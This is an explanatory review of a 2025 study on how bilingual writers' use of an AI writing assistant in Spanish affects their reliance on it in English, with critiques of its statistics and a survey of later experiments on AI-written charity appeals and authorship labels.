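# Choice independence and multilingual writing assistants: the "Mind the Gap!" study by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju

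## The question and the idea of choice independence

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju, is an experimental study of how people who write in two languages use an AI writing assistant. Products such as Grammarly and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes and rewrites text on request. The same model often works in many languages, but better in some than in others. The paper gives the example of a journalist who writes news articles in English and Spanish. The journalist notices that the assistant handles Spanish idioms and cultural references badly, so its Spanish drafts need a lot of editing. According to the paper, a rational writer would keep taking full advantage of the assistant in English and be more selective about using it in Spanish. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju suspect that many writers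 instead drop the assistant in English as well because of its problems in Spanish.

Researchers in this field use the word "reliance" for how far a person uses or accepts what an AI produces. Reliance is appropriate when it matches how good the AI is at the task. The journalist who gives up on a good English assistant because of a bad experience in Spanish relies on it too little. This is a carry-over, an effect of experience in one task or language on beliefs or behaviour in the next. A company that tests its assistant one language at a time would miss it even if every score were correct, because the tests would not measure how a bad experience in Spanish affects use of the English version.

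The question fits a line of work that Gadiraju has pursued for some years. He is an associate professor in the Web Information Systems group at Delft University of Technology, and his staff profile, TU Delft's *Ujwal Gadiraju*, lists "better reliance of humans on AI systems" among his goals. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making*, he called appropriate reliance the key to human-AI teams in which each side makes up for the other's weaknesses. He said it is hard to achieve because people struggle to judge whether to trust a particular piece of AI advice, and because an AI's performance on one kind of data may not predict its performance on another. Biswas is a doctoral candidate under his supervision and works on generative AI, according to TU Delft's *Shreyan Biswas* page. Erlei is an economist whose interests include behavioural and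 experimental economics, and the University of Göttingen's *Dr. Alexander Erlei* page lists joint papers with Gadiraju going back to 2020. His field is relevant because the study takes its standard of rational behaviour from the theory of choice under uncertainty.

### The independence axiom

That theory is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well given what one wants. It deals with lotteries. A lottery in this sense is any list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A person assigns each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and the value of a lottery L is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

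EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if to make this average as large as possible. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons do not run in a circle. Continuity requires that a lottery ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. The remaining axiom is independence. If a person prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then for any third lottery Z and any probability p above 0 and up to 1, the person also prefers

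pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.

The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a two-stage lottery in which the person plays X with probability p and otherwise plays Z. Since Z appears in both mixtures with the same probability, it gives no reason to favour either. The first mixture has expected utility p·EU(X) + (1 − p)·EU(Z) and the second has p·EU(Y) + (1 − p)·EU(Z), so the Z terms cancel and the difference is p·(EU(X) − EU(Y)). The value p = 0 is excluded because both mixtures would then be Z.

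Suppose someone prefers a 50% chance of £10 to a sure £4. Let Z be a ticket that pays nothing and let p be one half. A coin toss then decides whether the person gets the original option or the worthless ticket, so the 50% chance of £10 becomes a 25% chance, and the sure £4 becomes a 50% chance of £4. Under the axiom, this person must prefer the 25% chance of £10 to the 50% chance of £4. In utilities, with u(£0) set at 0, the first preference means that ½u(£10) is greater than u(£4), and halving both sides gives the second. Likewise, someone who prefers the sure £4 to the 50% chance of £10 must also prefer the 50% chance of £4 to the 25% chance of £10.

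Real people often choose differently. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to pairs of choices with this structure, and to a related pair with prizes in the millions, on which people tend to break the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects broke the axiom on the related pair. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), however, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju cite recent work that had trouble replicating some of these violations, and evidence that a good share of people comply with the axiom. They add that a few patterns, such as the special weight people give to certainty, have held up.

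Expected utility theory still has wide support as an account of how people ought to choose, though some theorists reject its independence axiom because they think a rational person may dislike risk in ways the axiom rules out. *Mind the Gap!* uses the axiom as a norm, since it describes writers who depart from choice independence as irrational.

### From lotteries to languages

The axiom itself does not cover learning how good a machine is, but a 2024 paper by Erlei and colleagues connects it to human-AI work. They consider a person who must make a forecast, either alone or by delegating it to an AI system. Neither option is certain to be accurate on the next case, so the person in effect faces two gambles and should pick the one with the higher expected accuracy.

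They then add a second task. In a version they call crude, someone who would delegate task A to an AI that is good at both A and an unrelated task B should also delegate A to an AI that is good at A but bad at B. Task B replaces Z, the part that should make no difference. Their example is a physician whose diagnostic system is useful for common illnesses such as flu and allergies but less reliable for rarer conditions such as epilepsy. The physician should be able to judge the system's advice on flu without being influenced by its lower reliability on epilepsy.

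This is an analogy, not a deduction. A mixed lottery ends in one of its two parts, whereas the physician has to deal with both kinds of patient. Erlei and colleagues also concede that forecasters differ from gamblers, because forecasters have some control over their own performance, may know more about one option than the other, and tend to be overconfident in their own forecasts.

Biswas and colleagues replace the earlier paper's tasks with languages. They use "choice independence" to mean judging an AI in each language by its record in that language, and adjusting one's use of it separately for each. Suppose the journalist's experience in English shows that drafting with the assistant is better than drafting without it. If poor Spanish drafts then reverse that ranking for English, the journalist has violated choice independence.

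The argument depends on changes in task B having "no informative value" for task A, as Erlei and colleagues put it. Biswas and colleagues treat the two languages as meeting this condition because they consider writing persuasive text in one language a distinct problem from writing it in another. The same three authors keep the assumption in a later study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), where they expect rational users to reset their beliefs about an AI at each new task. The assumption is disputable because one model produces both the Spanish and the English drafts. The experiments that directly measure users' beliefs are more relevant to it than a writing study can be.

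Someone who accepts the condition can still explain a violation in two ways. The journalist may wrongly come to believe that the assistant is weak in English, or may have a fairly accurate idea of its English and still decide badly. Biswas and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct, but they think it affects how long the problem lasts. Bad decision habits may fade with practice, but a false belief is harder to correct because a writer who has stopped using the assistant in English no longer sees its good drafts. They also cite evidence that first impressions of an AI have a strong influence, and that people who have seen one make early errors often continue to use it too little, even after practice with nothing at stake.

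### Why charity advertisements, and why English and Spanish

Earlier tests of choice independence with AI used abstract tasks. In the 2024 experiment, for instance, participants predicted the water needs of two invented crops, and the AI's errors were exact numbers that anyone could compare across tasks. Writers get no such error score for a paragraph. Biswas and colleagues wanted a setting in which people learn about the assistant from noisy impressions, as they do at work, and never find out its true quality. They chose writing because it is among the most common uses of LLMs, people know it well, and multilingual writing is widespread.

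The study used persuasive writing, and charity advertisements in particular, partly because experimenters can measure an advertisement's effect by showing it to readers and counting the money those readers give. Another reason was a gap in the research. Earlier studies had found that LLM-written text can shift political attitudes and vaccine uptake, but little was known about whether it can raise donations, and psychologists had no agreed model of what makes a charity appeal work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju chose the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) as politically neutral and known across countries, so that neither party loyalty nor distance from the cause would affect donations much. They acknowledge that a short advertisement gives a writer little room to show skill and that people's willingness to give to charity is hard to change, so a difference in how writers used the assistant might have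 no detectable effect on donations.

English was the obvious baseline because it is the leading high-resource language, meaning one with plenty of text for training models. Spanish is also high-resource but has far less text. It made up about 2% of the training data for one Google model cited in the paper, compared with nearly 80% for English. How much this difference matters depends on the test. On a broad exam-style benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English and 84% in Spanish. Smaller open models did much worse with Spanish vocabulary. In a 2024 study by Javier Conde and colleagues, a small model from Meta's Llama 2 series correctly defined 42 of 100 Spanish words and used 3 of the 100 correctly in context.

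These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. The experiment also used a model from that period, Meta's later but still small Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Biswas and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. It did much better in English at following instructions and on a set of video-game dialogues built for detecting persuasion, but equally well in both languages at paraphrasing. They read this as support for their expectation that writers would get output of different quality in the two languages. The support is indirect, since recognising persuasion in a dialogue is a different skill from writing a good appeal for a wildlife charity.

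A language with less training data than Spanish would have contrasted more sharply with English. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju chose Spanish because it is widely spoken and they could find enough writers fluent in both languages on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They suggest that their results may be a lower bound, because worse drafts in another language might put writers off more. But they acknowledge that a very large gap could instead weaken the effect, by making it obvious to writers that they should judge the assistant separately in each language. Writers may also generalise more readily between Spanish and English than between Chinese and English, but the study can't test this because it covers only one pair of languages.

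### The four questions and the two experiments

Biswas and colleagues set out four research questions:

1. How does an LLM's performance in one language affect how much writers use it in a second language, when the task is persuasive writing?
2. How do differences in the use of the LLM across languages affect the persuasiveness of the advertisements?
3. How do human writers, humans working with an LLM, and LLMs alone compare at persuading people to give?
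4. How do donors' beliefs about who or what wrote an advertisement affect their giving?

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju preregistered two experiments. In the writing experiment, 32 bilingual writers each produced one English and one Spanish advertisement for the WWF with the assistant's help. Sixteen wrote in English first (the English-first group) and 16 wrote in Spanish first (the Spanish-first group), which let the researchers compare English advertisements written before and after the writer had used the assistant in Spanish. Other writers worked without the assistant. In the donation experiment, a separate set of participants each read one text and divided £1.50 between themselves and the WWF. Most read an advertisement from the writing experiment, and the rest read either one that the LLM had written alone or the charity's own mission statement. They then stated a source belief, a guess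 at whether a human or an AI had written the text.

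## The writing experiment: language order and use of the assistant

### The tool and the model

The writers worked in a modified version of ABScribe, a writing environment that Reza and colleagues designed for comparing several versions of a passage side by side. Biswas and colleagues set it up with three kinds of AI help. The AI Drafter inserted new text into the document when a writer typed "@ai" and a request, then pressed enter. Six buttons, called recipes, rewrote a selected passage in no more than two sentences. Two recipes added a personal story about either the good a donation does or the harm that follows without one, two made the same points with statistics, and two stressed either the immediate or the lasting effect of giving. A separate button continued an unfinished sentence by three to five words, like autocomplete in commercial products.

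The writing assistant ran on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The team had a single graphics card, so they considered only models of about this size. Of these, Llama 3.1 had the best average on three standard tests. Meta had released it in July 2024, and the writing experiment took place on 21 August. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Spanish among the eight languages that the Llama 3 models officially support.

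The assistant put each writer's request inside a fixed set of English instructions, whichever language the writer used. Biswas and colleagues state that every prompt ended with an instruction to keep the language of the input text, but the Drafter's prompt printed in the paper has no such line. If they used the printed version, a writer who typed a request in English while working on the Spanish advertisement may have received English text unless the request asked for Spanish. That would have made the Drafter more awkward to use in Spanish, however good its Spanish was.

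### Was the assistant worse in Spanish?

The study's interpretation depends on the assistant having performed worse when the writers used it in Spanish. Biswas and colleagues ran three benchmarks to check this, which gave the following scores.

| Benchmark | English | Spanish | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, accuracy at turns 1 / 2 / 3 of a conversation | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.42 | does not apply |
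| Recognising paraphrases, accuracy | 51% | 54% | about 50% |
| Detecting persuasion, ROC-AUC | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

Only the first row, which covers the first turn, clearly supports the premise. It is also the most relevant row, because the Drafter handled each request as a fresh prompt. On that turn the model scored 0.75 in English and 0.43 in Spanish, so a writer who asked for a hopeful appeal of a certain length would have had a noticeably better chance of getting it in English.

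The paraphrasing benchmark tests whether the model can tell if two similar sentences mean the same thing. Its scores of 51% and 54% are about what random guessing would produce, so the model could not do the task in either language. The scores don't indicate how well it rewrote a passage in Spanish.

Biswas and colleagues take the third row as evidence that the model is better at producing persuasive text in English. The number is a ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen persuasive line a higher score than a randomly chosen unpersuasive one. A model that guesses gets 0.5. Llama scored below that in both languages, so it tended to rank unpersuasive lines above persuasive ones. Reversing its rankings would give 0.62 in English and 0.71 in Spanish, which would put Spanish ahead. It is hard to see how this result could support a claim about which language produces better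 advertisements.

The writers' own opinions would have been better evidence. After each advertisement, they rated each feature's usefulness from 1 to 100 and answered questions about what the model could do. But Biswas and colleagues plot the usefulness ratings only in normalised form, and consider them hard to interpret because some writers had used the features much more than others. The writers probably noticed that the drafts were worse in Spanish, but this is unconfirmed.

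Professional writers did see a difference around that time. In *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) surveyed 301 of them in January and February 2025. Those who used chatbots in a language other than English rated the chatbot's performance in that language, with English fixed at 10. Spanish averaged 8.27.

The gap has since become very small on some tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each Claude model's score on exam-style questions as a percentage of the same model's English score. In Spanish, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 98.1%. Longer tasks still show larger differences. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks in apps such as email and calendars, and found success rates 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower across ten other languages than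 in English. If the writing experiment were repeated with a leading model, bilingual writers might have little reason to prefer English. The problem Biswas and colleagues describe is now more likely to arise with small models or with languages that have less training data. In Yoruba, for example, Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% of its English score.

### The writers and their task

Biswas and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people with writing-related jobs, including teachers, translators, journalists, copywriters and creative writers. They admit that they had to define "writer" broadly to find enough people. The English-first and Spanish-first groups each had eight native English speakers and eight native Spanish speakers, all proficient in the other language. A difference between the groups therefore can't come from one having more native English speakers.

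Another 16 native English speakers each wrote one advertisement in English, and 16 native Spanish speakers each wrote one in Spanish, both without AI. These two groups provide a comparison for the donation experiment. They can't show how language order affects use of the assistant, because they didn't have one.

Each advertisement had to be at least 70 words long. The bilingual writers received £5 and the others £3. The most persuasive advertisements earned a bonus of £4 for the top 20%, £6 for the top 10% and £10 for the top 1%. The bonuses gave writers a financial reason to use the assistant if they thought it would improve their text.

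Before the first advertisement, the bilingual writers watched short animations about the tool and practised using it, with a checklist that showed which features they had tried. They then read the WWF's mission statement, answered two questions about it, wrote the advertisement and filled in a questionnaire. They repeated these steps, including the practice session, in the other language. The Spanish-first writers therefore had a chance to try the assistant in English just before they began their English advertisement. If their experience in Spanish discouraged them from using it, it did so despite that chance.

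The researchers also recorded how long writers spent outside the writing window, but not what they did there. Some may have consulted another chatbot or a translation program. A writer who did so would count as a light user of the Drafter despite relying heavily on AI.

### What the writers did

The main result is that the 16 English-first writers used the Drafter 28 times for their English advertisements, while the 16 Spanish-first writers used it 10 times. The Spanish-first writers averaged 0.63 uses each, 64% fewer than the English-first writers' 1.75 (t = 2.2, p = 0.04). Fewer of the Spanish-first writers tried the Drafter at all. Biswas and colleagues cite this as evidence that the English-first writers didn't use it more merely because they disliked the drafts and kept asking for new ones.

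In Spanish, the order had the opposite effect. Writers who had already written in English used the Drafter more for their Spanish advertisement than writers who started with Spanish (t = 2.58, p = 0.017).

The Drafter was the most popular feature, and the researchers concentrate on it because it writes from scratch and depends least on their own choice of recipes. They also calculated a preference score for each feature by dividing the number of times a group used it by the group's total uses of all features. In their chart of these scores, no feature has much more than a quarter of the total, so most uses of the assistant were of features other than the Drafter. Some recipes showed the same effect of language order and others did not.

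Advertisement lengths followed a similar pattern to the Drafter counts. The English-first group wrote longer advertisements in both languages, averaging 243 words in English and 194 in Spanish, compared with 183 and 159 in the Spanish-first group. But lengths varied so much between writers that these differences have t-values of only about 1.2 and 1.5, so chance could easily have produced them.

### Measuring similarity to the AI's text

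A count of uses does not reveal whether a writer kept what the Drafter produced. Biswas and colleagues therefore compared each finished advertisement with the text that the AI had generated for it. They used embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and lower when they diverge. If a writer received n pieces of AI text, the score is

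similarity = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where cᵢ is the cosine between piece i and the finished advertisement, and the weight wᵢ is the length of piece i divided by the length of the advertisement.

Suppose the AI produced a draft of 120 words with a cosine of 0.8 and a rewritten passage of 30 words with a cosine of 0.4. The score is (120 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4) / 150 = 108 / 150 = 0.72. The length of the advertisement divides every weight, so it cancels out. With the same cosines, these 150 words of AI text would score 0.72 in an advertisement of 160 words or one of 600. The score therefore does not measure how much of an advertisement came from the AI. Writers who generated no AI text have no score, because both sums are zero and the ratio is undefined.

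The similarity score for English advertisements was 14.7% higher in the English-first group than in the Spanish-first group, and it was higher with all three embedding models the researchers tried. They report no significance test. The difference is also not fully independent of the Drafter count. A whole draft resembles a finished advertisement more than a continuation of a few words does, so a group that asks for more drafts will tend to score higher even if its writers are no more willing to keep the assistant's text. In Spanish, the two groups' scores differed by only 1%, although the English-first group had also used the Drafter more. Biswas and colleagues therefore describe the effect of English on later use in Spanish as absent or moderately positive.

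### Carry-over or a difference between the groups?

The English-first group used the Drafter more than the Spanish-first group in both languages. Carry-over could explain this if a disappointing start in Spanish discouraged one group and a good start in English encouraged the other. But the same difference would appear if the English-first group happened to contain more people who like drafting with AI.

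Statisticians have long dealt with this problem in crossover trials, where half the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the first period is an ordinary randomised experiment, since no treatment precedes it. The second-period comparison combines the treatment effect with any difference between the two carry-over effects. Most researchers regard carry-over as a nuisance. In the writing experiment, carry-over is the effect of interest, but the design is poorly suited to measuring it.

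Four quantities can affect the results. Let s be the effect of having written in Spanish first on later use of the Drafter, and e the effect of having written in English first. Let p be the effect of doing any second task, for instance because the writer is tired or can reuse ideas from the first advertisement. Finally, let g be how much more the English-first group would have used the Drafter anyway. Comparing second advertisements with first ones in the same language then gives

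English: p + s − g

Spanish: p + e + g

The English figure is about −1.1 uses per writer, and the Spanish figure is positive. Biswas and colleagues attribute the first to a negative s. General fatigue, a negative p, can't by itself explain the results because it would have lowered use in Spanish as well. A positive g produces both results even if s, e and p are all zero. Fatigue combined with a positive e could also produce them. Writers might use the Drafter less in any second task, while a good experience in English increases their use in Spanish by more than fatigue reduces it. That would still be carry-over, but it would not mean that the Spanish assistant had made anyone less willing to use the English one.

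The p-values already partly account for g. A value of 0.04 means that two groups of writers with no real difference between them would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence against chance, but the t-test is only approximate for small counts in which many people score zero and a few score high. Here, three writers with six extra uses each would account for the entire difference of 18. The Spanish result does not independently confirm the finding, since it comes from the same 32 people. If keen users were over-represented in the English-first group, both comparisons would be affected.

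Such an imbalance is plausible because professional writers' chatbot habits vary too much to balance out reliably between two groups of 16. Ivanova and colleagues found that these writers tend either to avoid chatbots or to rely on them heavily. In their study, 73% used chatbots, and 56% of those users did so almost always. Nearly half of the users who knew another language used AI only in English.

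The similarity scores are slight evidence against the explanation that the English-first group simply liked AI more. If it did, its Spanish advertisements should also have been closer to the AI's text, but they were hardly closer at all. However, a positive carry-over from English to Spanish should have had the same effect, and the score measures reliance too indirectly to settle which explanation is right.

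A larger sample would help, though it might need to be considerably larger. Liu and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, a test for carry-over has less power than a test of the treatment itself using only the first period. This is because the carry-over test in effect compares one group's total use across both advertisements with the other group's total, so the large differences between individual writers remain in the comparison. Only a large gap can reach significance in a small study, so the 64% drop is probably an overestimate even if the effect is real.

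Penn State's *15.2 - Disadvantages*, a lesson in an online statistics course, recommends using designs that separate treatment effects from carry-over effects rather than trying to fix the problem with a test afterwards. The obvious addition to this experiment is a group that writes two advertisements in English. The second advertisement would show how much people use the Drafter in English after an earlier English task, and comparing this group with the Spanish-first group would remove p from the calculation. A short task with the assistant before the experiment, language-neutral if possible, would give a baseline for estimating g.

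### Gaps in the reporting and the authors' own limits

Biswas and colleagues report 48 participants in three conditions, but their count of 96 advertisements, 48 in each language, requires 64 writers, with 32 people writing two each and 32 writing one each. Excluding the Spanish speakers who worked without AI gives 48, so the description of the participants may have been written before the researchers added that group. This discrepancy does not affect the Drafter comparison, which involves only the 32 bilingual writers.

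Biswas and colleagues say the experiment was preregistered but do not link to the registration. The registered plan matters because the researchers had several measures to choose from, and the clearest results come from the Drafter count. They say their code and data are openly available on a project website. Counts for each writer would show whether a few heavy users account for the difference, and would allow a test better suited to small counts than the t-test.

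The researchers acknowledge that the study had a limited number of writers because bilingual ones were hard to find. They tested only one tool and one model, neither designed for persuasive writing, and writers might have used a more refined assistant more. They add that familiarity with similar systems could have affected participants' behavior. Each writer produced only two advertisements, so the researchers can't say whether the Spanish-first writers would have returned to the Drafter after more practice in English.

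## The donation experiment: how persuasive the advertisements were

The Spanish-first writers used the AI Drafter less, but this would hurt a charity only if their advertisements raised less money. Biswas and colleagues used the donation experiment to test whether they did.

### The task

The readers came from Prolific and all lived in the United States. Each received £1 for taking part, on top of the £1.50 to split with the WWF. The text stayed on the screen while they chose an amount and answered questions about it. Native English speakers read English texts and native Spanish speakers read Spanish ones. There were nine conditions with 80 readers each.

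| Text | Readers in English | Readers in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| WWF's mission statement | 80 | none |
| Advertisements by English-first writers, with the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Advertisements by Spanish-first writers, with the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Advertisements by people working without AI | 80 | 80 |
| Advertisements by Llama 3.1 alone | 80 | 80 |

Each advertisement condition used 16 different texts, so about five people read each one. The mission statement served as the baseline, but only in English. Every group read something before choosing, so the experiment can compare the texts with one another but can't show whether any of them raised more than no text at all.

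The paper has a few reporting slips. It mentions eight conditions in the text and nine in the table, and the chart of donations leaves out the Spanish advertisements that Llama wrote alone. Of the 760 people recruited, 43 failed an attention check and 3 withdrew their consent, which leaves 714 rather than the stated 720. A difference of six people would hardly change the results. The omission from the chart matters more, because readers can't see how Llama did on its own in the language where it was supposed to be weaker.

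### What the readers gave

Of the 720 readers, 568 donated a total of £518, or £0.72 per reader and about £0.91 per donor. Average donations did not differ between conditions. In both languages, the English-first writers' advertisements raised about as much as the Spanish-first writers', although the English-first writers had used the Drafter more.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that advertisements like these have little influence on giving, so a violation of choice independence "cannot meaningfully affect donation outcomes" in this task. If they are right, there is less reason to think that the Spanish-first writers' advertisements raised less money because the writers used the Drafter less. But the conclusion depends on how well the experiment could detect a difference.

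The one exception was whether people gave at all. In one condition with advertisements written without AI, apparently the English one, 25 readers (31.25%) gave nothing, compared with 13 (16.25%) of those who read the mission statement (χ² = 4.97, p = 0.026). In their introduction, Biswas and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that people writing alone are less effective, but in their discussion they call it "minor evidence". "Minor" fits better, because there were four English advertisement conditions to compare with the mission statement, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The comparison also does not show that the assistant helped, since the mission statement was not written with it. Showing that would require comparing advertisements written with and without the assistant, and the researchers report no such test.

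### How large a difference could have gone unnoticed

A failure to find a difference says little without some idea of how large a difference the experiment could have found. The paper's comparison of men and women allows a rough estimate, which is not the researchers' own. Women gave £0.83 on average and men £0.56, with a t-value of 6.6. Dividing the gap of £0.27 by 6.6 gives its standard error, about £0.041. The sample had roughly 418 women and 295 men, so the standard deviation of individual donations was about

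0.041 / √(1/418 + 1/295) ≈ £0.54.

This is large compared with the mean of £0.72, because some people keep everything and others give it all away. For two conditions of 80 readers, the standard error of the difference is then

0.54 × √(2/80) ≈ £0.085.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power). With the usual 5% significance threshold, that requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is £0.24, or about a third of the average donation. The experiment could not reliably detect smaller differences. Even if two conditions had raised exactly the same amount, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −£0.17 to +£0.17.

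One could combine the two languages, because the English-first writers used the Drafter more in both. Comparing all 160 readers of their advertisements with all 160 readers of the Spanish-first writers' advertisements would lower the detectable difference to about £0.17, which is still almost a quarter of the mean. These figures are also slightly too low, because they are calculated as if the readers were independent, even though groups of five read the same text.

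The readers also rated how emotionally engaging and informative the text was, and how likely they were to share it or look for more information. Ratings like these can reveal differences that don't show up in donations, but they don't measure how much money a charity would raise.

### Guesses about who wrote the text

After donating, readers said whether they thought the text came from a person or AI, and their answers had almost no connection with the truth. About 57% guessed AI when no AI had been involved, 54% when a person had written with the assistant, and 58% when Llama had written the text alone. The question had no "unsure" option, so some answers may have been close to random.

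Even so, readers' guesses about authorship were correlated with how much they gave. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, language, ethnicity and region of birth, readers who guessed a human author gave £0.088 more (standard error £0.040). Their odds of giving anything (the number of givers divided by the number of non-givers) were 1.75 times as high, which does not mean they were 1.75 times as likely to give. In the unadjusted data, the share who gave nothing was almost 50% higher among those who guessed AI. The paper reports p = 0.001 for that difference, but its χ² of 5.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016.

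Most of the association came from Spanish-speaking women. Those who guessed AI gave £0.73 on average, while those who guessed a human gave £0.94 (p = 0.007). Of those who guessed AI, 23% gave nothing, compared with 6% of those who guessed a human. Spanish-speaking men showed much smaller differences in the same direction, and Biswas and colleagues saw no such effect among English speakers.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju write that beliefs about AI "can influence altruistic behavior", and suggest that charities may benefit from drawing attention to the people behind their appeals. But they did not assign these beliefs at random, and asked about them only after the donation. People who kept the whole £1.50 might have decided that AI wrote the appeal because this made them more comfortable with giving nothing. A flat or clumsy advertisement could have made readers both suspect AI and give less,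 and the published regressions can't rule this out because they do not control for which advertisement a person read. People who distrust online appeals in general might be more likely to suspect AI and less likely to give, whichever advertisement they read.

Among Spanish-speaking women, the p-value of 0.007 would remain significant after a correction for testing four groups of readers, so there probably was an association between belief and giving. But the published regressions don't show whether it was stronger than in the other groups. Testing that would require an interaction term, which estimates how much the association differs between groups, whereas these regressions estimate a single association for everyone. Any difference between languages could also come from the advertisements themselves, since only Spanish speakers read the Spanish texts. The researchers describe the pattern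 as cultural and gendered but acknowledge that they can't explain it.

### Other experiments on AI-written appeals

Later experiments have found that AI can raise more money than people. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six short social media posts for six cancer charities, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants did not know who had written which post, and could divide a $0.10 bonus among the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were students and graduates with training in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, the human writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%.

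These differences are small, and the design was well suited to detecting them. Every participant saw both kinds of post, so differences in personal generosity largely cancelled out. However, the six charities were competing for the same ten cents. The AI posts clearly received a larger share of the money, but some of that share might have gone to the other charities if the AI posts had been worse. An advertisement that readers see on its own, as in the WWF experiment, may have less of an advantage.

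Caffier and colleagues' results also suggest that the WWF experiment had too few readers to reliably detect a realistic effect. In their first experiment, posts written entirely by AI received about 12% more than posts written entirely by people. A gain of 12% on an average donation of £0.72 is less than £0.09, and detecting it with 80% power would take more than 600 readers per condition, while the WWF experiment had 80. The English-first and Spanish-first writers differed by only about one use of the Drafter per English advertisement, so any effect on donations was probably even smaller.

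The effect of AI was much larger in live conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 people chat by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had collected money for that charity for years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and Claude raised them by 21.3, a difference of 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on the new donations.

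This result counts against the idea that appeals for charity barely affect giving. The WWF experiment could have missed an effect of this size, since 14.7% of £1.50 is £0.22, slightly less than the smallest difference it could reliably detect. But the result doesn't mean that a better model would have made the WWF advertisements much more effective. In separate experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. When they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, it did no better than elite debaters who had trained against it. A writer working on a single advertisement has time to revise and can make it as long as the AI's, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear. The researchers did not test these limits on donations.

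"Mind the Gap!" found that help from a small and now old Llama model made no difference to donations. The later experiments also used different models, the leading ones of 2025 and 2026, and a writer who neglects a current model may be giving up more.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

Experiments that assign authorship labels at random avoid the main weakness of the source beliefs, which is that participants chose what to believe. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.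 The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80).

That interval allows for a modest effect, such as a reduction of 2.89 points, which would be about 30% of the messages' average effect. The paper's title is therefore more definite than its data justify. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a small difference. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, which is how human-written text would usually appear. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points.

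Labels seem to do more harm to requests for money. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with fundraising letters that varied who wrote the letter and whether readers learned that AI was involved. Letters by people and by AI increased donations by similar amounts when readers did not know about the AI. When they did know, the increase disappeared, even if AI had only edited a letter a person had written. This is the closest comparison to the WWF experiment, and it supports both of its main results on giving, that AI-written appeals did about as well as human ones and that people gave less when they thought AI was involved. Because the researchers controlled what readers knew, the second result is causal in this experiment.

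Other studies had similar results, though several measured clicks or willingness to give rather than donations. Clicks on a charity's Facebook appeal fell by about 25% when a note said that AI had made the image, according to *1 Fundraising finding*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Zhao, Zhou and Chen from the fundraising company MarketSmart. People who learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal were less willing to donate and thought the charity less sincere. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) describes studies in which people were less willing to give when they learned that AI rather than a person had designed an appeal, because they suspected manipulation. The effect was weaker when the charity explained that AI kept its overhead costs down.

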